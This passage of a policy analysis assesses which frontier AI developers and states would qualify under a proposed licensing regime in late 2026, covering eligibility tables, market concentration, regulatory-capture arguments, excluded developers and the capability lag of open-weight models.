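These verdicts apply to the law in force in December 2026, so New York's RAISE Act doesn't yet count. No state is known to have accepted outside verification of how it regulates frontier developers, and no international body exists to carry it out. Every state therefore fails the high bar, though the EU and China each already have an authority that can block a release.

| State | Low bar (binding law that lets a public body demand safety information) | High bar (authority able to block training or release; outside verification accepted) | Main reason |
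|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pass | Fail | California's SB 53 is in force; the president opposes international regulation |
| China | Pass | Fail | Regulator can demand information and refuse a public launch; rules deal mostly with content |
| European Union (for France) | Pass | Fail | Commission can demand information and withdraw models; no outside verification |
| South Korea | Pass | Fail | Ministry can inspect; very low fines and no outside verification |
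| United Kingdom | Fail | Fail | Strong testing institute without legal powers; no frontier AI law |
| Japan | Fail | Fail | Duty to cooperate without penalties |
| Canada | Fail | Fail | Proposed law died in 2025; voluntary code |
| United Arab Emirates | Fail | Fail | Guidance only, as far as published rules show |
| India | Fail | Fail | Voluntary guidelines |

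## Who passes all the criteria, and how concentrated the group is

No developer passes all four entry criteria at the high bar, because no home state does. At the low bar, Anthropic is the only developer that certainly passes. Eleven others might, depending on facts that outsiders can't currently check.

### The combined verdicts

The table combines the verdicts on all 24 candidates for December 2026. Each cell gives the low-bar verdict, then the high-bar verdict. A question mark means "cannot be told from public evidence" and also covers security verdicts marked "unconfirmed". An asterisk marks a developer that publishes some models and withholds others. A published model would fail the security criterion, so the verdicts for these developers are based on an application with a closed model.

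| Developer | Computing power | Weight security | Safety practice | Home state | All four at the low bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pass / Pass | Pass / Fail | Pass / Fail | Pass / Fail | Pass |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | Pass / Pass | ? / ? | Pass / Fail | Pass / Fail | ? |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Pass / ? | ? / ? | Pass / Fail | Pass / Fail | ? |
| Microsoft, Amazon, ByteDance, Tencent* | Pass / ? | ? / ? | ? / ? | Pass / Fail | ? |
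| Moonshot, Naver*, LG AI Research* | ? / Fail | ? / ? | ? / ? | Pass / Fail | ? |
| Alibaba* | Pass / ? | ? / ? | Fail / Fail | Pass / Fail | Fail |
| Mistral* | ? / Fail | ? / ? | Fail / Fail | Pass / Fail | Fail |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | ? / Fail | Fail / Fail | Fail / Fail | Pass / Fail | Fail |
| Xiaomi, SK Telecom | ? / Fail | Fail / Fail | ? / ? | Pass / Fail | Fail |
| Cohere*, Preferred Networks*, NTT | ? / Fail | ? / ? | ? / ? | Fail / Fail | Fail |
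| Technology Innovation Institute, Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | ? / ? | Fail / Fail | ? / ? | Fail / Fail | Fail |
| Sarvam AI | ? / Fail | Fail / Fail | ? / ? | Fail / Fail | Fail |

One developer passes the low bar if every question mark counts as a fail, and twelve pass if every question mark counts as a pass: seven from the United States, three from China (Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent) and two from South Korea (Naver and LG AI Research). The twelve drop to nine if Tencent, Naver and LG apply with published models.

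The twelve have very different prospects. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI pass three criteria and lack only a verdict on security, which one published document from each might settle. Moonshot passes only the home-state criterion. If it had an independent 50% chance of passing each of the other three, it would have a one-in-eight chance of passing them all. The most realistic licensed group at the low bar is therefore five American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and the concentration calculations below use those five.

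No one passes all the criteria at the high bar on either reading. Even if the United States accepted outside verification and set up an authority that could block training, Anthropic would still fail on security and safety, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would fail on safety.

### Removing one criterion at a time

Dropping a criterion shows which developers it alone keeps out. The table does this for the low bar.

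| Criteria applied | Passes if "?" is a fail | Passes if "?" is a pass | Who enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 12 | |
| Without computing power | 1 | 12 | Nobody |
| Without weight security | 5 | 14 | OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI on the strict reading; Xiaomi and SK Telecom on the generous one |
| Without safety practice | 1 | 14 | Alibaba and Mistral, on the generous reading |
| Without home state | 1 | 15 | Cohere, NTT and Preferred Networks, on the generous reading |

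The security criterion accounts for most exclusions on the strict reading, mainly because evidence is missing. The computing power criterion excludes nobody, since no candidate demonstrably fails its low bar, although it is unclear whether fourteen of them meet it.

Five developers would still not qualify if the authority dropped any single criterion, because each fails at least two. DeepSeek and Z.ai fail on security and safety. The two Emirati developers and Sarvam fail on security and home state. A change in home-state law would help a developer such as Cohere, but it would not be enough for Sarvam if Sarvam kept publishing its weights.

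At the high bar, without the home-state criterion, the generous reading admits Microsoft, Amazon, ByteDance and Tencent but none of the five leading candidates. Those four pass because so little is known about their safety practice, while the five leading candidates have disclosed enough to fail. Giving applicants the benefit of the doubt would therefore reward them for disclosing little, so a licensing authority would have to make applicants prove that they meet each criterion.

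### Four requirements or a points total

An authority could add up points instead of requiring a pass on every criterion. For example, it could give one point for passing each low bar and a second for passing each high bar. It could then set the pass mark at four points, which a developer would get by passing all four low bars and no high bar.

This could change the outcome for Alibaba, which passes the low bar for computing power and home state. If it applied with a closed Qwen model and its security program also passed, it would have three points. It would have none for safety, because it had published neither a framework nor dangerous-capability results. If it also contracted for enough chips to meet the high bar for computing power, it would have four points and get a license. Under the four-requirement rule, more chips wouldn't help, and Alibaba would have to publish its framework and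 test results.

The argument for points is that authorities make mistakes. If an authority judges each criterion correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, an applicant that deserves to pass all four will do so only 66 percent of the time. Under a points system, an applicant could still pass after one wrong verdict. But a right of appeal can also correct wrong verdicts, without letting a developer make up for missing tests with hardware. An authority that still wants points could keep security, safety and home state as minimum requirements and use points only to set the conditions of the license.

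### How concentrated the five would be

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results. The U.S. Department of Justice's explanatory page, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, for an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A market with only one firm has an HHI of 10,000.

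For a group of n members, the index can also be written as:

HHI = 10,000 / n + the sum of (each share − 100 / n)²

The last part is zero when all members are the same size and positive otherwise. A group of five therefore can't score below 2,000, and a smaller group has a higher minimum. A group of six equal members would score 1,667.

The 2023 American merger guidelines, written under President Biden, treat a market with a concentration index above 1,800 as highly concentrated (U.S. Department of Justice, *Guideline 1*). The 2010 version set the line at 2,500. The Trump administration kept the 2023 version, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said in February 2025 that stability was good for enforcement. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats the 2023 guidelines as current.

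Any licensed group of five or fewer would therefore exceed the threshold, whatever its members' sizes. The estimates of computing power can only show by how much. Epoch AI's median figures for December 2025 give these shares of the five developers' combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 668 |
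| Anthropic | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 16.3% | 264 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 10.0% | 101 |
| **Total** | 100% | about 2,220 |

The five are only a little more concentrated than five equal firms would be. If xAI dropped out, the index for the remaining four would be about 2,620. The index by home state is 10,000, because all five are American.

There are no comparable estimates for the wider group of twelve, so the index can only be partly calculated. If the labs at Microsoft and Amazon joined the five and each used about 400,000 H100-equivalents, the index would fall to 1,800. The twelve would remain very concentrated by home state. Even if each license counted equally, seven American, three Chinese and two South Korean licenses would give an index of about 4,310.

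### Errors in the index and what it misses

The index depends on where each developer falls within Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges. It is about 2,060 if the five developers are as close together as those ranges allow, and about 2,810 if they are as far apart as possible. Either extreme would require several errors to coincide, so the true figure is probably well between them.

The figures are also a year old, and Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. Adding the highest estimate for those chips raises the index to about 2,330.

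A rental contract can change the index by a similar amount. xAI has agreed since December 2025 to rent out Colossus 1, and counting it as Anthropic's in that month's figures would raise the index by 140 points, to about 2,360. The guidelines treat an increase of more than 100 points as significant when a merger causes it in a highly concentrated market. A rental is not a merger, and the next contract could reverse the change.

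Ownership links are harder to include in the index. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The size of these stakes in December 2026 is unconfirmed. The index treats Google and Anthropic as fully independent competitors. If they acted as one company, the index would rise by about 1,000 points, to 3,220. A minority stake doesn't give Google that much control, so the effect of the link is between zero and 1,000 points.

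Computing power is also an imperfect proxy for each firm's share of product sales, which the merger guidelines use, because a developer may have many chips but few customers. xAI's tenth of the computing power is little evidence of whether businesses regard Grok as a substitute for Claude. The index is best understood as a rough measure of how unevenly the capacity to train new models is spread across the licensed group.

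### Landlords that compete with their tenants

Some of the cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic would want licenses too. Google rents chips to Anthropic and trains Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft have their own AI labs and stakes in the leading startups. Because five American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips, a customer that fell out with one would probably have to rent from another.

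A cloud provider could affect a customer's eligibility under the compute criterion by letting a contract expire or by giving new chips to its own lab first. This would be a weak threat to the largest customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was getting 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents from two Amazon campuses at the end of 2025. If Amazon had withdrawn all of them, Anthropic would have been a much weaker competitor, but by the median estimate it would still have had about 500,000, more than it needed to stay eligible under the high bar.

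A newcomer is in a worse position, because a startup that rents 40,000 chips from one company passes the low bar only as long as that company agrees to keep renting to it. The compute criterion would give the chip owner a kind of veto that it doesn't have today. Losing the contract would delay the startup's training run in any case, but under the criterion the startup could also lose its license, and the next chip owner might hesitate to sign a contract with an unlicensed developer.

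The security criterion gives landlords more influence over large tenants too, because a tenant can't install guards or replace network equipment in somebody else's building. If a landlord refused to make the changes SL4 requires, or to let inspectors in, its tenant would have to remove the weights from that site or fail the criterion. A landlord could refuse for honest reasons, such as cost or other customers' privacy, and an authority would struggle to tell these from an attempt to disqualify a rival.

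Cloud companies also depend on the AI developers that rent their chips. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic plausibly used around 58 percent of the capacity of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Amazon would have struggled to find another customer of that size for a chip of its own design. Cloud companies also earn money when they sell the developers' models. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million from such sales in 2025, or 8 percent of its revenue. But these terms can change quickly. OpenAI used to receive 20 percent of the revenue when Microsoft hosted its models, and has received none since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026.

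Suppliers in this industry sometimes try to cut off competitors. In 2026, OpenAI planned to end a SpaceX-owned coding tool's access to its models, but later reversed the plan. A licensing authority could reduce the danger by giving a developer time to find new chips before it lost its license, and by requiring licensed data centers to admit inspectors at a tenant's request. It could also drop the compute criterion, which would remove one of the two ways a data center owner could disqualify a tenant, without admitting any developer that demonstrably fails today.

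### Whether incumbents would write the rules

Critics of licensing argue that the present leaders would shape the criteria to suit themselves and then use them against newcomers. Economists call this regulatory capture. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Much of the cost of getting a license is the same for every applicant, so it weighs more on small developers.
2. Officials depend on the largest developers for technical knowledge.
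3. Those developers benefit from rules that they can meet and newcomers can't, and they will use their influence to get such rules.
4. A licensing law would therefore protect the leaders from competition, whatever its stated purpose.

Dean Ball makes a broader version of this argument, which doesn't assume that the industry captures the regulator. His article *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, prompted by the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, rejects licensing modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. He doubts that a single body could understand all the risks of a general-purpose technology. He also expects AI companies and groups that oppose AI to put political pressure on it, and he thinks a license would concentrate too much power over the technology in one place. On his account, hostile officials could refuse every applicant, and officials captured by the industry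 could refuse newcomers. He would rather have transparency laws, government testing for national-security risks and a network of private organizations that check developers' claims.

Dario Amodei's proposals have drawn accusations of regulatory capture all year. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his call for a blocking power would bring new charges that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driver's licenses. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly response outside Anthropic when Amodei published his five principles on November 30. The principles don't formally create a license, but Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*,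 an issue of his industry newsletter, that a power to stop training when safeguards lag behind capability comes close to a license to train.

**Fixed costs.** Sacks gave the most specific argument about costs in his reply to the November essay. He said Anthropic was lobbying for a coverage threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In a passage quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he wrote that a startup that adapted an open-weight model of that size would presumably take on the full set of duties.

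A rough calculation supports his concern about the threshold. Assume a compliance office costs $10 million a year. That would add 0.7 percent to the cost of a 10^27 FLOP run, which is about $1.4 billion, and 7 percent to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. A 10^25 FLOP run costs only about $14 million, so the same office would add more than 70 percent. A developer that small might not even qualify for a license under the compute criterion.

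But his example leaves out the money test in Anthropic's June framework, which would exempt almost every startup. It is unconfirmed whether the draft Sacks attacked kept this test. If it did, most of his objection on behalf of startups fails. He seems open to a narrower law. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing in October that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

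Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, objects to that narrower kind of law. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a partisan site, summarizes his view that rules aimed only at frontier labs let firms with large legal teams write the rules and shut out competitors. A narrow law would spare the small developers Sacks has in mind, so Le Pogam's argument applies to a firm about to cross the threshold, whose costs would jump just as it started to challenge the leaders. Phasing in the duties would soften that jump, but a license is hard to phase in because a developer either has permission or doesn't.

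Governments' dependence on the leading labs' knowledge is the hardest step to dispute, since governments have few experts of their own and the labs have seen failures that nobody outside has. Even the criteria used here reflect this dependence. The duty to stop in the high safety bar comes from Amodei, and the low bars reward published documents, of which Anthropic produces unusually many, so it is unsurprising that Anthropic is the only confirmed pass. Public funding for independent testers would reduce the dependence, though training enough of them would take years.

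**The leaders' motives.** OhmyNews finds the timing of the November essay suspicious, because Google's Gemini 4 had just overtaken Claude in several areas and because a company under pressure gains if everybody slows down. In September, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared Anthropic to a drug maker designing the approval process for its own industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants regulation and agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think a company winning the race should decide how to slow it.

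Amodei replied to the August criticism that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. The November plan gives this some support. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help improve its successors, which could erase most of the leader's advantage. That wait is also much longer than the 14 days Anthropic plans to impose on itself, according to InfoCom. At the high bar, Anthropic would fail to meet the duty to stop that Amodei proposed.

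None of this establishes Amodei's motives. A speed limit helps a leader that expects to be overtaken, and Amodei writes openly that Anthropic has more influence on safety when it is ahead. Critics and supporters could both cite that statement. A rule can benefit both the person who proposes it and the public, so legislators would learn more by working out whom each criterion excludes than by judging the person who proposed it.

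The argument that the leaders' influence will shut out newcomers holds only if that influence produces criteria that exclude newcomers who are as safe as the incumbents. A criterion that excludes a developer because a criminal gang could steal its weights isn't a disguised trade barrier, even if it helps Anthropic. It also matters how much discretion officials have. When the American government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without published criteria, a newcomer couldn't have known what to prepare. Published requirements with a right of appeal would give it a standard to meet. According to Parekh, this is why Amodei asks for a defined administrative process. Le Pogam replies that Amodei spends pages on making AI behave and none on making the regulator behave. A defined process answers this only in part, because officials can still write the process badly.

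*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would avoid the problem by relying on product liability instead of approval. Liability doesn't let incumbents decide who may enter, but it favors firms that can afford long lawsuits, and it can't fully compensate victims of a catastrophe if the damages exceed the developer's assets. A legislature could combine the two approaches. Under Amodei's plan, developers would remain liable even if they had met every safety requirement.

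### What a license adds to the cost of entry

The usual reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that high costs already keep new developers out. The concentration index of 2,220 describes developers in December 2025, when none of them needed a frontier AI license, so licensing can't have caused that concentration.

A license would exclude some developers for reasons other than cost, although cost explains the size of the leading group well. At the high bar, twelve of the 24 candidates in the matrix fail on computing power, so cost could explain much of their exclusion. At the low bar, twelve also fail overall, but none demonstrably fails on computing power. They fail because they publish their weights, have no safety framework or come from a state without a binding law.

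For eleven of those twelve, outsiders can't tell whether they have enough chips for a low-bar run, so cost might have kept them from the frontier even without licensing. Alibaba, the twelfth, has the computing power but would be refused a license for its safety practice. It could qualify by publishing a framework and test results.

A license would also outlast the cost barrier. If better methods let a developer reach the frontier with a tenth of the computing power, a competitive run would cost about a tenth as much. But a compute criterion fixed at 10^26 FLOP would stay there until lawmakers amended it, and the leading developers would have little reason to ask them to. A criterion for weight security wouldn't become outdated in the same way, since a cheaper model can be just as dangerous if stolen.

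A license also gives the public some power over the leading developers, because an authority can suspend a careless incumbent, whereas high chip prices constrain only the firms that can't pay them. Whether licensing entrenches the group further depends partly on whether the authority would use that power against a company as large as Google or OpenAI. If it only ever refused newcomers, licensing would entrench the incumbents, as critics argue, even if every criterion had a sound safety reason.

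## Who would be left out

Of the twelve candidates that fail at the low bar, seven usually publish their weights, four had no published safety framework by June 2026, and six come from a state without a binding law. Five of the twelve fail on two grounds and are counted twice. Some would probably fail on computing power too if the sizes of their fleets were public. How long a developer would need to qualify depends largely on why it was excluded, because a company can write its own safety framework but depends on its state to pass a law.

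### Too few chips: India's national model

In April 2025, the Indian government chose the startup Sarvam AI to build a national language model and gave it access to 4,096 H100s for six months. By the formula behind the compute bars, those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, an eighth of the low bar. Sarvam's current fleet is unconfirmed.

India's national AI program has about $1.2 billion to spend over five years. That could pay for a low-bar run, but a high-bar run would cost more than the program's whole budget. Once it had the money, India might need a year to get enough chips, provided the United States kept allowing their export.

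The chips alone wouldn't be enough to qualify, because Sarvam usually publishes its weights and India relies on voluntary guidelines. Sarvam could stop publishing its weights, but it would still need the government to change the law. South Korea's AI law took effect 13 months after parliament passed it. The European Union took more than five years to get from the first draft of its AI Act to the point when the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. If India's government wanted to qualify, two to five years is a reasonable guess for how long it would take.

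A state that would be left out may not want to qualify. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment, describes national projects as mostly aiming for cheaper, multilingual models suited to local markets. Such models would probably stay below a coverage threshold of 10^26 FLOP and need no license. South Korea is much closer to qualifying because its law already meets the low bar and it has large chip orders.

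### Published weights: Z.ai

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai can never qualify with that model because its weights are already public. To qualify with a later model, it would have to keep the weights closed, protect them to SL3, and publish a safety framework and the results of dangerous-capability tests.

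A developer can stop releasing its weights fairly quickly. Meta released its open Llama 4 in April 2025 and its closed Muse Spark a year later. Building a serious security program would probably take a year or two. Z.ai would also have to start publishing the kinds of tests it has mostly left to others. CAISI noted that the company had reported no results for cyber capabilities or safeguards. In CAISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

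Z.ai controls all of these changes, but they could be expensive. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, less than the cost of one low-bar training run, though it could probably raise the money given its stock market value of about $65 billion in July. It might also lose customers who want to run a model on their own servers if it stopped releasing its weights. Its access to chips depends on the US and Chinese governments, and only the Chinese government could accept the outside verification that the high bar requires.

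Caputo and colleagues suggested offering free evaluations and safety certification to open-weight developers to draw them into regulation. That would lower the cost of testing for a company like Z.ai, but the company still couldn't recall weights after publishing them.

### Weak safety practice: Mistral and xAI

Mistral could fix its main failure by producing a safety framework and test results for its flagship model. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments gave themselves about nine months to publish a framework, and xAI took six months to turn its February 2025 draft into a final version. Mistral could plausibly do the same within a year. The European Commission, which can already demand safety information from Mistral, could also push it to do so.

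Mistral would also need a flagship model with closed weights and adequate security, and enough chips in service. Meeting those requirements would probably take longer than preparing the documents. Its home state, France, would not disqualify it under the low bar.

xAI has published a framework and already passes the low safety bar, though narrowly. At the high bar it would need an independent audit and someone with binding authority to stop a training run. In July it was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, as TechCentral reported, although Elon Musk called Hassabis's plan a good starting point for discussion. Musk could create a body able to overrule him in a matter of months. Whether he would leave it alone afterward is harder to predict.

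### A careful firm in a state that stays out: Anthropic

If the United States refused to join, Anthropic would be excluded however good its safety and security were. The country would need a national authority able to block training, and it would have to accept outside verification. Unless Trump changes his position, both are unlikely before the next president takes office in January 2029, and negotiating the terms would take more time.

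Parekh says Amodei offers his principles to American states and foreign governments as well as to Congress. California could therefore act before Congress, but the high bar requires a national authority, and the Constitution forbids states to make treaties. The company could not easily move abroad either. The directive on Fable 5 showed that the federal government can keep foreigners from using an American model, and the government could use similar powers against a developer that tried to move its weights abroad.

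Voluntary limits wouldn't solve this problem either, because other states would still have only the company's word to rely on. On the day Amodei published his principles, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that they specified no role for government and no means of enforcement.

### Young laboratories and universities

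Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI each raised about $2 billion in 2025 before releasing a frontier model. Their funding, chips and releases as of December 2026 are unconfirmed. At $2 to $2.60 per chip-hour, renting the 32,000 H100s needed to meet the low compute bar costs roughly $560 million to $730 million a year. Two billion dollars would cover about three years of rental, with nothing left for salaries, so a lack of money alone wouldn't exclude them at first.

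The safety bar is a bigger obstacle because it requires test results for the applicant's current flagship model. A laboratory without one can't comply, and it never will if it needs a license to train its first frontier model. An authority could avoid this by licensing the training based on a safety framework and a security program, then requiring test results before release. Under that rule, a well-funded laboratory might qualify in about a year. Reflection AI would also have to give up its plan to publish its weights.

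Safe Superintelligence said at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so a regime that licensed only releases might not reach it for years. Hassabis's plan exempts startups, according to TechCentral. If the exemption depended on a company's age or revenue, a laboratory with billions of dollars could train a very capable model without any review.

University researchers mostly wouldn't need a license, because a university with 300 H100s would take about 26 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Losing access to the models they study would affect them more. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that some safety research requires access to the weights. If the regime led developers to stop publishing weights, universities would need supervised access to licensed models. They couldn't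 arrange this alone, but an authority could make it a license condition.

The times in the table are rough estimates and assume that the parties want to qualify.

| Applicant | What would have to change | Time | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Many more chips, closed weights, a binding Indian law | Two to five years | Company for weights; Indian government for law and much of the money |
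| Z.ai | Closed flagship, SL3 program, framework, test results, confirmed chips | One to two years | Mostly the company; governments affect its chips |
| Mistral | Framework and test results; also a closed, secured flagship and confirmed chips | Under a year for the documents; longer for the rest | Mostly the company |
| Anthropic, if the United States stays out | National blocking authority and outside verification | Probably 2029 or later | American government |
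| Young laboratories | Chips, security program, framework, and a rule for applicants without a flagship | About a year | Company; the licensing authority for the rule |
| Universities | Research access to licensed models | Perhaps a year | Licensing authority and license holders |

### How close they are to the frontier

Open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for the excluded developers' models, since some excluded developers keep their models closed and some likely license holders release smaller open-weight models. But researchers have measured open-weight models better than any other group, and the strongest recent ones are Chinese.

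In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. This test was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5 percent of the resampled comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average score gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

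Both estimates of the lag may be too short. Developers can tune their models to well-known public benchmarks, and Epoch AI cautions that open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In CAISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on a public set of science questions, level with Claude Opus 4.8, but only 42 percent on a private test of moving software between programming languages, where Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so comparisons of public models leave those out.

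Britain's AISI tested only hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. It also tested them on simulated company networks, including one where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations and they contain no active defenders. Its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not cover biology or AI research.

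The gap in hacking ability had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so it seemed to be closing. But the models that GLM-5.2 matched were released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

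A lag in months also doesn't measure how much more the leading model can do. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 had caught up with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while Claude Fable 5, then the best closed model, scored 60. If progress speeds up, a four-month lag will mean a larger gap in ability.

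### Whether exclusion would defeat the regime

One argument against licensing is that outsiders can build models nearly as capable as licensed ones and have reason to do so, and the regime's members can't stop them. If so, the rules would restrain only the developers that accept them, and dangerous capabilities would spread anyway.

The measured lag supports the claim about nearly equal models, as does the small amount of computing power used to train some of them. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26, though it calls the Grok 4 estimate speculative. The two models score almost the same on Epoch's index. A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's needs fewer than 1,900 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilization. A Chinese company can still rent about 750 H100s abroad without an American license, enough to finish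 the run in about seven and a half months.

A licensing regime with a 10^26 FLOP threshold wouldn't even require Moonshot to get a license for such a run. Training Moonshot's later models may have taken much more computing power, and none of these figures include experiments or failed runs.

Future lags may differ from past ones. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie paper by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy (2026), describes a possible "Chokepoint World", in which computing power brings dramatic gains, the leading companies learn to block distillation, and export controls hold. The gap between American and Chinese models would then grow rapidly. A licensing regime could help widen the gap by making its members guard their weights and methods. It could also narrow the gap if license holders had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve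 its successors, as Amodei proposes. Outsiders could then close up to three-quarters of a four-month gap during a single wait.

Outsiders have reasons to build. According to the Stanford FSI memo, foreign governments' main worry after the Fable shutdown was an American "kill switch", and they worried much less about the model's possible dangers. Refusing to license their own developers would probably add to that worry. But many governments want reliable access to AI more than they want a frontier developer, and the regime could offer them that access.

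Whether members could stop an outsider depends on what the outsider needs from them. TechCentral cites Tom Wheeler, a former American communications regulator, who thinks international standards in banking and against money laundering worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. Supporters of licensing expect chips and market access to give it similar force. This would work only if outsiders need members' chips or customers, members stay united, and outsiders that meet the conditions can trust that they will get what they were promised.

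Mistral and Naver would feel this pressure strongly, since they depend on Nvidia's chips and have customers in countries that might join. Chinese developers would feel it less, because the United States already restricts their access to chips and a threat to withhold more would have little effect. The regime would have to offer them something in return. As with Hassabis's plan, members could do little to control published weights by restricting market access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that, by August, the White House had not included open models even in its own voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk.

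The Stanford FSI memo reports that many countries don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner. A government that expected Washington to break its promise would have little reason to give up its own project in return.

The disagreement is mainly about how much computing power a dangerous model requires. If it takes 10^27 FLOP and outsiders can't copy a better model's answers, controlling chips could keep them well behind or get them to join. If 10^25 FLOP is enough, members would have to police clusters of a few thousand chips, which is much less realistic. The 2026 evidence favors the critics on whether outsiders can build models about half a year behind the frontier. It more weakly supports the claim that outsiders could reach the frontier itself, or serve a strong model to hundreds of millions of people, without large fleets of chips.

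Even if the critics are right about the models, the regime could still delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, though not prevent it. AISI regards the delay as time for defenders with access to better closed models to prepare. That time could help a great deal with software but much less against a new pathogen, and defenders would have to be quick. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

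### What states without a licensed developer could do

A state with no qualifying developer could still join as a rule-maker. Only about 30 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's roughly 180 member states run nuclear power plants. Britain could contribute its AI testers, and the Netherlands has leverage through ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Countries without such assets would find it harder to become rule-makers. TechCentral points out that nothing in Hassabis's plan gives African governments a say in which models reach their markets.

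Such states might ask for guaranteed access to licensed models in return for safety commitments. The Stanford FSI memo considers this bargain most workable for countries with something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. It warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because suppliers will then look elsewhere. Many governments also consider job losses more urgent than the catastrophic risks the commitments would address.

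**Aligning with a licensed state** is faster. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which gave up some independence and used its money and energy to obtain American data centers and access to advanced models. Chatham House recommends a written agreement that states when either side may suspend the arrangement. The need for one became clear in the summer of 2026, when Washington cut off all foreign users less than two weeks after Anthropic had announced access to Mythos for governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, as Winter-Levy and his co-authors recount.

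In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers should concentrate on adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, where they could lead. This strategy requires dependable access to frontier AI. The summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation treats which contracts and institutions could guarantee that access as an open question.

**Building a frontier model** would make a state less dependent on foreign developers, though it would probably still need foreign chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) judges that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own. *Capability club*, from the European think tank ECFR, proposes that the EU, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and Australia share the costs. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that such countries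 pool their data and share the expensive first phase of training. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes a smaller partnership of India, France and Japan, and compares it to Airbus, which European countries created because none could compete with American aircraft makers alone.

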